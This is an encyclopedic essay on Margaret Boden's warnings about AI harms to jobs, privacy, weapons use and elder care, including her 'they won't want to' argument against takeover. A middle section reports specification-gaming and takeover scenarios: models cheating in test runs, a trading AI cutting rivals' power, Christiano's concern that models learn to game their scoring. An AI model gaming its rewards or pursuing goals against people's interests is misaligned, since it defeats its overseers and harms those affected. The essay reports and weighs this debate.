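# Margaret Boden's warnings about near-term AI harms: jobs, privacy, weapons and care robots

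## Who Margaret Boden was, and why she put present harms before superintelligence

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British cognitive scientist and philosopher of artificial intelligence (AI). She spent most of her career at the University of Sussex and is best known for her work on creativity, but from the 1970s she also wrote and spoke about the harm AI might do to society. She thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can, was remote and might never arrive. She also thought that AI already in use, or close to it, threatened people's jobs and privacy, and that automated weapons were a serious danger. She considered machines a poor substitute for human company, above all for elderly people.

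Boden developed her views on these matters in a long public argument about the Singularity, the supposed point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and goes on improving itself. Some people fear the Singularity as an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Boden thought this fear was mistaken, but she was glad that it made AI researchers look at the dangers she considered real.

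### Career

Boden came to AI from outside computing. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), she took undergraduate degrees in medicine and philosophy at Cambridge, intending to become a psychiatrist. She then taught philosophy at Birmingham for three years before going to Harvard to study psychology. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), a book from a used bookshop, gave her the idea that psychologists could apply the concept of a computer program to all of mental life. She said it changed her life "in five minutes" (Rosenwald, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*, New York Times, 2025). She joined Sussex in 1965, helped develop what the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls the world's first academic programme in cognitive science, and became founding dean of the university's School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences.

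She was not a programmer. Her book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) ran to hundreds of pages without a line of code, as she pointed out to O'Connell (2017), in *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*. She wanted AI to help us understand the mind better, and the main lesson she drew from it was how powerful and subtle the human mind is. This probably explains much about her forecasts. She compared programs with everything a person's mind does, and by that standard even a program that beat the world's best Go players fell far short.

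Despite her doubts, Boden engaged with people who worried about superintelligence. According to the announcement of her lecture *Human-level AI* (2015), she sat on the 2008–09 presidential panel on long-term AI futures at the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, and took part in the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI. She later advised the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, a forum for British parliamentarians. She died in a care home in Brighton on 18 July 2025, aged 88.

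### Her warnings from 1977 to 2018

Boden named much the same dangers for four decades, though the emphasis moved:

- In 1977 Boden, in *Social implications of intelligent machines*, a paper for electronics engineers based on chapter 15 of her book of that year, listed privacy, unemployment, leisure, centralised political power and military misuse. She then passed over all of these, as problems that AI shares with ordinary computing, and concentrated on dehumanisation. Many people assume that no mechanism can be free or responsible. Clever programs, she feared, might lead such people to stop seeing themselves as responsible for their own choices.
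- In 1990 she contributed a chapter, "The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence", to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. There she set out four kinds of destruction that people feared from AI: physical, political, economic and moral.
- Boden (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence: Cannibal or Missionary?*, warned that the public might credit programs that look sensible with far more power of inference than they have, and urged people not to hand over human responsibility to them.
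- In 2010 she belonged to the British group that drafted the Principles of Robotics, five rules for people who design, sell and use robots.
- In her Cambridge lecture of June 2015 she named unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots, some of them military.
- In March 2017 she wrote an essay for the website Robohub, *Artificial intelligence* (2017), in which she was "prudently pessimistic" about military uses, privacy and employment, and singled out computers as carers for elderly people as a particular worry.
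- In September 2017, at University College Dublin, she added that new jobs would go mainly to highly educated people, and that young professionals who lean on AI might never learn to handle the hard cases.
- In November 2018 Boden (2018), in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, an interview for the British Academy, asked who would pay for a universal basic income and whether every country and armed group would show restraint with military AI. She said that she did not envy any of her four grandchildren.

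In 1977 Boden treated weapons and unemployment as familiar topics that she didn't need to discuss further. By 2015 they were near the top of her list, and the older worry about dehumanisation had become a more concrete one about machines taking over conversations and care that people used to give each other. She made all of these statements before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

### The 2015 lecture

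Boden set out her priorities most compactly in her lecture of 19 June 2015, hosted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose researchers study human extinction. In the title, she asked whether human-level AI was looming or illusory. She began by claiming that human-level AI is harder than most people think, and gave three obstacles.

One obstacle was relevance, which Boden called a conceptual version of the frame problem. The frame problem comes from AI based on formal logic. A program that reasons from explicit statements has to work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged, and the list of unchanged things is endless. Moving a chair, for example, does not change the color of the walls or the date. People ignore such things without effort. Relevance poses the same difficulty for thinking in general, because a system has to find the few facts that bear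 on a question without checking everything else it knows.

Another obstacle was the lack of a semantic web, a planned version of the web whose pages would carry machine-readable descriptions of what their contents mean. Programs could then draw inferences from those descriptions instead of matching strings of letters. The remaining obstacle was computer vision.

Boden had long known about these difficulties. In the 1977 paper she described a circular problem for any speech-recognition program. The program must divide a continuous stream of sound into words before it can understand the sentence, but it cannot find the words without some understanding of the sentence. On vision, she thought a household robot might soon be able to put a misplaced waste-paper bin back beside the desk, but only if the rest of the room was unnaturally tidy and the furniture was standard.

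She concluded from the three obstacles that AGI "isn't on the horizon" and might never come, though she did not think it impossible. In *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, a June 2016 Q&A with her publisher, Oxford University Press, she said there was nothing magical about the brain, that computers could conceivably simulate the principles it works by, and that AI which equalled human intelligence could probably also surpass it. But she thought AGI would be too difficult and too expensive in practice, because it would require a complete theory of human psychology, which faster hardware would not supply. AI in 2016 consisted of many separate, very narrow intelligences, and most researchers had given up on combining them.

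Boden had some reason to distrust optimistic AI forecasts. Her 1977 paper reports a survey in which AI professionals predicted commercial speech-understanding programs by 1983 and domestic robots by 1995. She remarked, correctly, that such predictions tended to underestimate the difficulties. By 2018 she could count at least half a dozen waves of AI hype in fifty years.

Boden then argued that without AGI there can be no Singularity. In her book *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), she allowed that it was possible in theory, but Physics World's *An artificial threat?* (2016) summarises her view as being that it was effectively never going to happen in practice. The inference from no AGI to no Singularity is weaker than it looks, because self-improvement requires a system that is very good at AI research. Such a system might still be hopeless at comforting a child or tidying a room, and so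 fall well short of a full human mind.

Boden ended by turning from the Singularity to the present. She said there was "already plenty to worry about", and that further advances in AI would add to it. She gave believers in the Singularity some credit, because worry about it, though she thought it illusory, had alerted the AI community and others to the dangers of unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots. People were at last taking these dangers seriously. She told O'Connell much the same thing two years later.

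Boden ranked dangers by how likely and how near they were, and gave little weight to their severity. Someone could accept everything she said about the difficulty of AGI and still disagree with her priorities, because the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, applies this principle to later critics who wanted to drop existential risk in favour of immediate harms, including the editors of *Nature*. "Possibly never" is not a low enough probability to justify ignoring a risk of extinction, and Boden gave no figure.

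### Whether a machine has to want anything

By 2018 Boden had a further argument that did not depend on the difficulty of AGI. She told the British Academy that robots would not take over, both because they would not be intelligent enough and because "they won't want to". Machines want nothing, she said, and do what people design them to do. She made the argument at greater length in *Robot says* (2018), an essay for the magazine Aeon that she adapted from a lecture at Cambridge that June. She argued there that nothing matters to a computer because it has no needs. If that is right, even a very intelligent machine would have no motive to seize power.

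In the same interview, Boden conceded, without elaborating, that machines trying to solve the problems people give them "might come up with solutions which don't suit us".

Peter Hankins picked up this point in August 2018 on his blog Conscious Entities, apparently without having seen the concession, since the interview came out later. He agreed that no computer of the time had anything like human motivation. But he thought Boden had not dealt with the possibility that machines might do bad, out-of-control things without human motives and without caring about the outcome. Learning systems already had a habit of finding cheats that the people who set the task had never imagined. He imagined a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions, which might pursue it by forcing everyone else off the road. (He found it a stretch to suppose that a supercomputer would enslave humanity in order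 to make paperclips, a stock example in this debate.)

The discussion under his post contains a fair defence of Boden. One reader argued that programmers have always had to deal with unforeseen consequences, that the usual consequence is a program that doesn't work, and that testing will improve along with the systems. Another replied with the example of an AI that trades shares on the news and has to be faster than its rivals. It might discover that it can win by shutting down their power supply. It could do this without being programmed to attack a power grid or resenting anyone, as long as it chooses its own intermediate steps.

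Hankins seems to have the stronger argument. A takeover motivated by hatred or ambition would require a machine with desires, and Boden gave reasons to doubt that there will be one. But people who fear AI takeover mostly worry about a system that pursues a badly chosen goal very competently, and her own concession allows for such a system.

Companies now measure the kind of cheating Hankins described. Gray Swan, a security startup, published results for 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These were only tests, and cheating on a task is a long way from taking over anything. The wide spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem. Still, "solutions which don't suit us" were common in some widely available models.

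Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, connects this sort of behaviour with catastrophe. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, Forbes Australia reported that month. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Other experts disagree with him. But his argument does not depend on machines having cravings or feelings, so "they won't want to" does not rebut it. Boden's case against takeover then has to rest on her other reason, that the machines will not be intelligent enough.

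### Her forecast in late 2026

In Dublin in 2017, Boden said she was sceptical that AGI would arrive "within this century". She called predictions that it would arrive in 2030 "nonsense in my humble opinion".

AI has largely lost the narrowness she described in 2016. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, a job for which biologists normally use specialised software. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) that an engineer used a GPT-6 model to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves posed in 1991.

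Her account of what AGI would require has held up worse than her doubts about when it would arrive. The engineers who built these models had no complete theory of human psychology and no semantic web. They trained very large networks on ordinary text, along with much else. In 2018 Boden complained that language programs chose words using statistics about which words tend to appear together, without understanding any of them. A much more powerful, related method has since worked. One can still argue, as she would have, that such a model understands nothing, but she was forecasting what machines would be able to do.

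These results don't show that AGI has arrived, and forecasters disagree about how soon it will. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later dates for a related milestone, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the results above. Its dates assume that the milestone comes this century, so they can't show that Boden was wrong about the century. She was right to dismiss 2030 if the panel's dates are right, but badly wrong if the AI Futures Project is right.

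Boden's ordering of the dangers now needs a new justification. In 2015 she could put superintelligence last because there was no sign of it, but that reason is hard to defend when serious forecasters disagree about whether it is two years away or twenty-five. One could still put present harms first because they are certain, or because people know better what to do about them, though Boden did not need to make that argument in 2015.

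### Whether the two worries compete

Boden thought that fear of the Singularity had helped people notice nearer dangers. Many later critics of AI believe the opposite, that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

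Each participant in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated the different risks.

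Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The only sign that they distracted people from those harms came in the second experiment, where they reduced the harms' rated impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses (adjusted P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small difference in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

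The experiments also provide weak evidence of the effect Boden described. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The third experiment found a rise of 0.12 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction (adjusted P = 0.22). In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

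A survey using five headlines can show how individuals react, but not how governments and foundations divide their time and money, which is where the critics' complaint has most force. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it occurs in funding, expertise and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, alongside discussion of existential risk. That is somewhat reassuring, though attention to immediate harms might have grown faster if it had not had to compete with existential risk.

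Boden's claim was about AI researchers, and none of these works tests it directly, but she had seen the change first-hand on the AAAI panel and in Puerto Rico. Fear of extinction seems to be a poor way to rouse the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when the message is about nearer problems such as employment, unstable relationships and mental health. Boden had been talking about the first two for years.

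## Care robots and computer companions for elderly people

Boden argued more fully against machines as company for elderly people than against any other harm on her list. In her 2017 essay for Robohub, she accepted that an internet-connected system with personalised apps could inform and entertain a lonely person, monitor their vital signs, and alert a doctor or relative when necessary. She also accepted that a household robot could usefully fetch food from the fridge. But she doubted that any such machine could provide "genuine care or companionship".

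Boden introduced the problem with a trivial example, the automated phone menu. Sometimes the menu is annoying because only a person could answer the caller's question. It can also be upsetting because the caller can't express their feelings to someone who would understand and might even share them. Most of Boden's case rests on the point that better software can answer the question but can't provide someone who understands how the caller feels.

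### Sad memories and Bambi's mother

Boden imagined an elderly person talking emotionally about their past. An AI system might detect a limited range of feelings from the person's words, intonation, pauses or face, and reply, "I'm sorry you're sad about that." Boden called this reply "literally meaningless". She accepted that it might comfort a person with dementia, but she put "comforted" in quotation marks and asked how much human dignity would be lost.

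In Dublin that September she made the same point about a child. In her example, a robot nanny is minding a child who is watching *Bambi* and becomes distraught when the hunters shoot Bambi's mother. Boden told O'Connell that anyone who knew which film was coming could cheat by preparing a line for the robot. But even if the robot says that it is only a story, "there is no understanding". A parent would say more or less the same thing, so her objection was to the robot's lack of understanding rather than to its words.

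Boden predicted that a machine will never match an appropriate human response. She also claimed that the right words are empty when they come from a machine.

Boden had discussed robot companions by 2006, when her workshop paper *Robots and Anthropomorphism* considered the psychologist Neil Frude's 1983 prediction that people would become emotionally attached to talking robots. She agreed that they would, but thought Frude had badly underestimated how hard it would be to make the robots talk. To interpret every "it" in an everyday conversation, a program has to follow a constantly shifting focus of attention, which can require knowledge of practically anything. She expected at best a rather stilted companion with a few topics, such as football, which would include having views on David Beckham's looks. She did not expect a robot that could talk intelligently about virtually anything. "And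 a good thing too", she added, because Frude's vision of lonely old people with only robots to talk to sent shivers up her spine.

Chatbots no longer face that obstacle. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, explains the training method behind ChatGPT and many later language models. Crowd-workers pick the response they prefer from each pair, and their choices train a "reward model" that gives any response a numerical score. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Chatbots trained this way can talk about almost any subject and rarely mistake what "it" refers to.

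The claim about meaning still holds, and the way such chatbots are trained even supports it. When one says it is sorry that someone is sad, it does so partly because raters who have never met that person preferred replies like that. Christian compares the result to whatever a focus group would most approve of.

Boden had already distinguished talking from confiding in her three-page chapter *Conversationalists and confidants* (2010). Its one-line mock abstract is "Conversationalists, maybe – but confidants?" The chapter appeared in *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, which the Oxford Internet Institute describes as a book about software agents that would get to know their owners, who might well be elderly or lonely, over a long period.

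Boden had not always seen a machine's indifference as a fault. In her 1990 chapter for Kurzweil's book, she praised machines that never scorn a learner. These views are consistent, because a program with no opinion of its user puts a nervous student at ease, while on her view the same lack makes it a poor friend.

### Why Boden thought computers cannot care

Boden (2018), in *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden*, gave the theory behind these examples. This was the Cambridge lecture behind her Aeon essay, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

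1. People care about things because they have needs, and they share most of these needs with other people.
2. People also have goals, which differ a great deal from one person to the next, but they accept goals only in relation to their needs.
3. Computers have no needs, and therefore no real goals either.
4. So nothing matters to a computer, and it cannot care about anyone.
5. AI is therefore largely inappropriate wherever a relationship between persons should be crucial.

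(She also inferred that people cannot truly collaborate with AI systems at work.)

Boden's Aeon essay added that over-reliance on computer carers "would be a betrayal of the user's human dignity", as quoted in Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum*. She called dignity a fourth-level need in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which ranks human needs from food and safety at the bottom, through love and esteem, to self-fulfilment at the top.

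Boden cited Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who had objected in 1976 to giving computers any human function that involves respect, understanding and love. He called it "simply obscene". In the 1960s, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, one of the first programs that could convincingly simulate a conversation. He had not expected users to be so captivated, and their reaction alarmed him. The podcast 99% Invisible reproduces an exchange in which a woman tells ELIZA that she is depressed, and the program replies that it is sorry to hear it. Half a century later, Boden used nearly the same sentence as an example of a meaningless reply.

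Weizenbaum's reasons differed somewhat from Boden's, which concerned what can matter to a computer. He was concerned with what a computer can know. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he held that people know some things only through having a human body, and others only because other human beings have treated them as human.

Step 3 is the obvious place to attack Boden's argument. A reader of Conscious Entities claimed that a robot vacuum cleaner heading for its charger when its battery is low is exactly analogous to a hungry person. Another replied that the vacuum cleaner is a very clever arrangement of switches, like a thermostat, and "wants" electricity only metaphorically. Boden gave a better answer in her 2006 paper. Living things use energy to build and maintain their own bodies, which robots don't do. A flat battery doesn't damage the vacuum cleaner,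 but an animal that stops eating starts to break down.

But in that paper she also warned that it isn't obvious that a mind requires life, and that people usually assume this without argument. The 2018 argument comes close to doing the same. Hankins raised a related difficulty about the social side of human motivation. Computers can talk to people, and if Boden refuses to count that as social, she risks assuming her conclusion. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig, in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, accepted her contrast between people and present computers but thought some non-human system might one day have a meaningful form of subjectivity, though it would be hard to verify. These objections weaken the case for "never", but they give no reason to think that a care robot now on sale cares about its owner.

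Step 5 is weaker than it looks, because Boden conceded that cultures differ on which relationships have to be between persons, and she wanted designers and policymakers to bear this in mind. The concession is sensible, since customs about respect vary in other parts of life too. But it means we can't tell which jobs should be off limits to machines just from the fact that machines don't care, since a society that saw nothing disrespectful in a robot carer would presumably not be mistaken about robots.

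### The fourth Principle of Robotics

Eight years before the lecture, Boden had helped write a rule about this problem. In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for the arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots not to harm people and to obey them, and found them useless in practice because a robot can't know all the ways a person might come to harm. More importantly, the group thought any law should bind the people who make and use robots. They put five such rules online in 2011, and *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) published them formally. By then the British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, had incorporated them.

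The fourth rule forbids designers to make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and requires that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group found this the hardest rule to word. In their commentary, they welcomed robot toys that may give "pleasure, comfort and even a form of companionship" to people who cannot keep a pet. But they worried that once a user became attached to such a toy, the manufacturer might claim that it had needs or desires, and charge the user or the family for meeting them. They proposed guaranteeing users a way to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps by looking the robot up in a public register.

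The fourth rule is milder than anything Boden wrote on the subject alone, which isn't surprising in a document with fourteen authors. It treats companionship as a matter of consumer protection. Her 2017 objection would apply even if the family knew what the robot was and nobody profited from it, so the rule permits much of what she feared.

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, attacked the principles from the opposite side. He is a Sheffield academic and a director of a company that develops companion robots, so he has an interest in the matter. He found the commentary dismissive of robot companions and doubted that transparency would make people see robots as mere tools. In a 1944 study, people who watched an animation of simple moving shapes described them as characters with intentions, although nobody had deceived them. They could respond to the story, as an audience does at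 a play, and still know that they were looking at triangles.

Boden had supplied evidence for this herself in a 2006 paper, which quotes Sherry Turkle, a scholar with a good understanding of AI, on meeting the robot Cog at MIT. Turkle was sceptical of the project, but she felt happy when Cog's head turned to follow her, and found herself competing with another visitor for its attention. Boden thought the appeal of such robots would probably fade as people noticed how different they are from us. That may be true of visitors to a laboratory, but it is less convincing for someone alone in a flat all day, and a person with dementia may soon forget an explanation of the differences.

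### Whether robots take away human company

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, also criticized care robots, but with an argument that doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. They predicted that even if robots became good at some care tasks, economic pressure on the sector would mean that using them reduced human contact. They applied this even to cleaning, because an isolated person may look forward to seeing the cleaner.

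This is awkward for Boden, who was content to let robots do household chores. Frail people get much of their company from those who help with chores. If a robot fetches lunch, the person who used to bring it and stay for ten minutes has one less reason to visit. The Sparrows also shared her more controversial view that substituting robots for real social interaction is unethical in itself.

Noel and Amanda Sharkey collected evidence linking human contact to health in *Granny and the robots*. In one study of 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social engagement had declined between midlife and old age had a higher risk of dementia. In another, which followed 823 older people in Chicago for five years, the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Both studies are correlational, and early dementia may itself cause people to withdraw from company. The studies also compare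 more human contact with less, so they don't show how far a robot might make up for a lack of it, and the Sharkeys leave that question open.

The Sharkeys often agree with Boden. In their magazine article *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2014), they wrote that a robot may be able to hold your hand but cannot empathise. Yet their paper *Granny and the robots* contains the best counterexample to Boden's argument about dignity. A woman visiting her husband in hospital found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she complained, the nurse told her not to worry, as they would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys suggest that a robotic wheelchair controlled by the patient could prevent such scenes, and that some people might prefer a machine's help with washing or using the toilet.

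The wheelchair would have done more for the man's dignity than the nurse did, even though only the nurse was capable of caring. Maslow's hierarchy doesn't support Boden's argument here either, because it is usually read as putting lower needs first, and this man's need was among the most basic.

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, give the highest priority to an older person's autonomy, above safety and social connection. They developed their framework for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion. Sorell also helped draft the Principles of Robotics. If a middle-aged man starts a relationship with someone his family dislikes, the decision is his, even if his daughter cooks his meals. Sorell and Draper see no reason to treat him differently at 85, as long as he can still make decisions. By the same reasoning, if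 he likes talking to a robot, a philosopher's doubts about its inner life are no reason to take it away.

Sorell and Draper thought Care-O-bot had "presence", but that presence fell far short of care, and they suspected that a mixture of cheaper devices would serve most people better. By presence they meant that a person near the robot no longer feels alone, as a child may not feel alone with a familiar cuddly toy. Older people who spent short periods with it in an experimental smart home did respond in this way, and some could imagine becoming attached to it. But these short visits do not show how people would respond after years of living with a robot.

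The disagreement with Boden is narrower than it seems, because Sorell and Draper wrote about people who can decide for themselves, while her most troubling case was a person with dementia. The Sparrows' worry about costs is most serious when somebody else chooses for that person, perhaps a relative or a manager with a budget. The Sparrows' test was to ask older people, through organised deliberation, whether they want such robots at all.

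### Whether comfort needs a carer who feels

Boden opened the Aeon essay with Henry James's novella *The Beast in the Jungle*, using the character John Marcher to illustrate what AI is like. Marcher is helpful and considerate to his companion May Bartram for years, but learns at the end that she never really mattered to him. The story is also a good test of readers' intuitions about care. Although May received a great deal of attention, most people will feel that she missed out on something, whether or not that made her unhappy.

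May, however, could reasonably assume that Marcher cared, because people who behave as he did usually do. Someone who knows they are talking to software isn't misled in that way. So the fourth principle has a moral point even if transparency does nothing to prevent attachment.

Many things without feelings can comfort people, including music and teddy bears, because comfort is an effect on the person who receives it. Being cared about also depends on somebody else's attitude. Boden was right that present machines can't care about people, but it doesn't follow that taking comfort from them is degrading, since nobody thinks a widow loses her dignity when an old song consoles her.

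Some of what we want from a carer goes beyond comfort but doesn't require feeling. Christian describes a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what a person does, infers their goal and adopts it. A robot that sees someone reaching for a cup of coffee would hand it over (provided it has understood that the person, not the robot, should get the coffee). Children do this spontaneously at eighteen months. Christian thinks the technique captures an important part of care, since a carer uses their abilities to serve someone else's goals. But he thinks it is not enough, because a good carer also gives help that nobody asked for and sometimes refuses what a person wants. And an old person who can barely move may be unable to show the robot what they are trying to do.

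Boden's remark about betrayal makes more sense as a criticism of the people who arrange the care, since a robot can't betray anyone. A family that leaves its grandmother with a robot and stops visiting has let her down, and she may well conclude that she doesn't matter much to them. Boden's phrase was "over-reliance", which leaves room for some reliance. Velcro City largely agrees with Boden but focuses on the designers, whose priorities and prejudices guide a system if it has no cares of its own.

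### A human or nobody

The practical case for care robots is that there aren't enough human caregivers. Christian quotes the gerontologist Louise Aronson, writing in 2014, that the biggest argument for robot caregivers is "that we need them". In 2018 the Japanese government predicted a shortfall of 370,000 caregivers by 2025, and had already spent over $300 million on research into care robots. If an elderly person would otherwise have no company, it is beside the point that a robot talks less well than a sympathetic neighbour.

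Boden would have disputed that the alternative to a care robot is nobody. She wanted to keep humans in these roles, with robots as their aids, and hoped that the jobs would gain more respect and pay. Carers are scarce partly because of how societies treat them. But better pay won't produce more young workers in a country whose birth rate keeps falling. Governments are also unlikely to hire someone to sit with every lonely person each evening, so for those hours the choice is often between a machine and nobody.

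Care robots have arrived more slowly than headlines suggest. In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation about elder care in Japan, one speaker describes a decade of research on the country's millions of unpaid family carers, many of whom look after a frail relative around the clock. Feeding tubes and colostomy bags came up in that research, but robots and AI never did. Care homes may be different. Christian reports that in 2022 a group of nursing homes in Minnesota began introducing robots for residents with dementia.

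It is also unclear whether care robots will save much labour. In *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*, published in November 2025, Emmer De Albuquerque Green reported what care workers had told an Oxford project on generative AI. They feared losing their jobs, but also heavier workloads and unpaid hours learning to use the latest technology, though their fears do not measure the technology's actual effects. She also warned that people could lose access to human support if governments and care providers treat technology as the answer to loneliness and a shortage of carers without also paying for human carers.

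That warning makes the defence from autonomy conditional, because Sorell and Draper's older man can choose a robot freely only if he could have had a person instead. It also suggests that care homes buying companion robots should count the hours that staff and visitors spend with each resident before and after the purchase. Boden's objection is fairly weak if the robot adds to those hours of human company without reducing them. If the hours fall, the Sparrows were right about the economics, and a resident who says she likes the robot may be comparing it with having no company at all.

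## Jobs, deskilling and a basic income

Boden wanted to keep people in caring jobs before she began campaigning against care robots. In the 1980s she suggested that automation might move workers into such jobs, and she thought society could be better for it. By 2017 she expected the same process to leave many people worse off.

### How her view of work changed

Boden had passed over unemployment in 1977 as a familiar topic, but she took it up in a paper for an August 1983 meeting on the impacts of AI. The paper appears in Trappl and Vasko's collection, *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983). She expected AI to wipe out a large part of traditional manufacturing and clerical work. It would also create some jobs directly, such as programming, and people freed from the old jobs could move into education, leisure and care. But she wasn't sure that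 new jobs would eventually make up for the lost ones, as they always had before, because AI could potentially apply to every job in which personal human contact is not essential. She thought societies would need new ways of sharing out work and income, and that income might no longer depend closely on having a job.

The paper also describes possible benefits. Men would be freer to become nurses, teachers and social workers, and would have more time for family and friends. People might then think better of emotion in men, and society might become more convivial. The American AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who contributed to the same meeting, was even more enthusiastic. Nilsson (1984) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, and so should welcome machines that eliminate the work.

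In her 1990 chapter for Kurzweil's book, Boden hoped that automation could free people for family life and for service work in education, health and welfare. She said this would require a different distribution of income and a change in the work ethic.

Her later statements are gloomier, especially about the professions. In 1983 she thought that legal and medical programs might lower the status of lawyers and specialist doctors, but might also give them more chance to use their specifically human powers. In her 2017 essay for Robohub she wrote that many professionals would be "deskilled and displaced". Deskilling is the loss of skill that occurs when machines take over the tasks through which workers learn or maintain it. She also wondered whether enough tax base would remain to pay people an income without work. Her hope in 1990 had depended on politics as much as technology, and by 2017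 she seems to have lost confidence mainly in the politics.

### The comparison with the industrial revolution

Many economists think that automation creates about as much work as it destroys. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, quoted in the online mathematics magazine Plus, points out that people have repeatedly feared mass unemployment from technology "since the dawn of the industrial age". When a machine makes something cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, and either way somebody has to do the extra work.

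Whether an occupation grows or shrinks depends on how much demand rises when the price falls. Suppose software halves the time a firm's lawyers need to check a contract. If lower fees bring in three times as many contracts, the firm needs 50% more lawyer-hours than before, but if they bring in only a few more, it needs fewer.

Boden acknowledged to O'Connell in Dublin that the first industrial revolution, though unpleasant for some individuals, had brought more jobs and better pay to society at large. In her British Academy interview, she mentioned the jobs with horses that disappeared and the car mechanics who came later. She said new occupations were already appearing, and employers could not find enough trained data analysts, a job that had barely existed five years earlier.

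Boden replied that this time the new jobs would be open only to relatively highly educated people. She expected self-driving vehicles to put people out of work, and a redundant driver can't easily become a data analyst. Her argument is about who gains, and it could be right even if the total number of jobs doesn't fall.

Her doubt in 1983 went further, because it was about the total number of jobs. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to work the machines couldn't do. If AI can do everything except provide human contact, displaced workers will have far fewer jobs to move to. But this argument fits awkwardly with Boden's view that AI would stay narrow. The narrower AI remains, the more work it leaves for people, which strengthens the economists' case. She could reply that many narrow systems might together cover most jobs, even if no single system could do them all.

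### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could automate their tasks. They compared employment in each group, by age, with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

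Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

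Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals or resignations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mainly use it as an aid.

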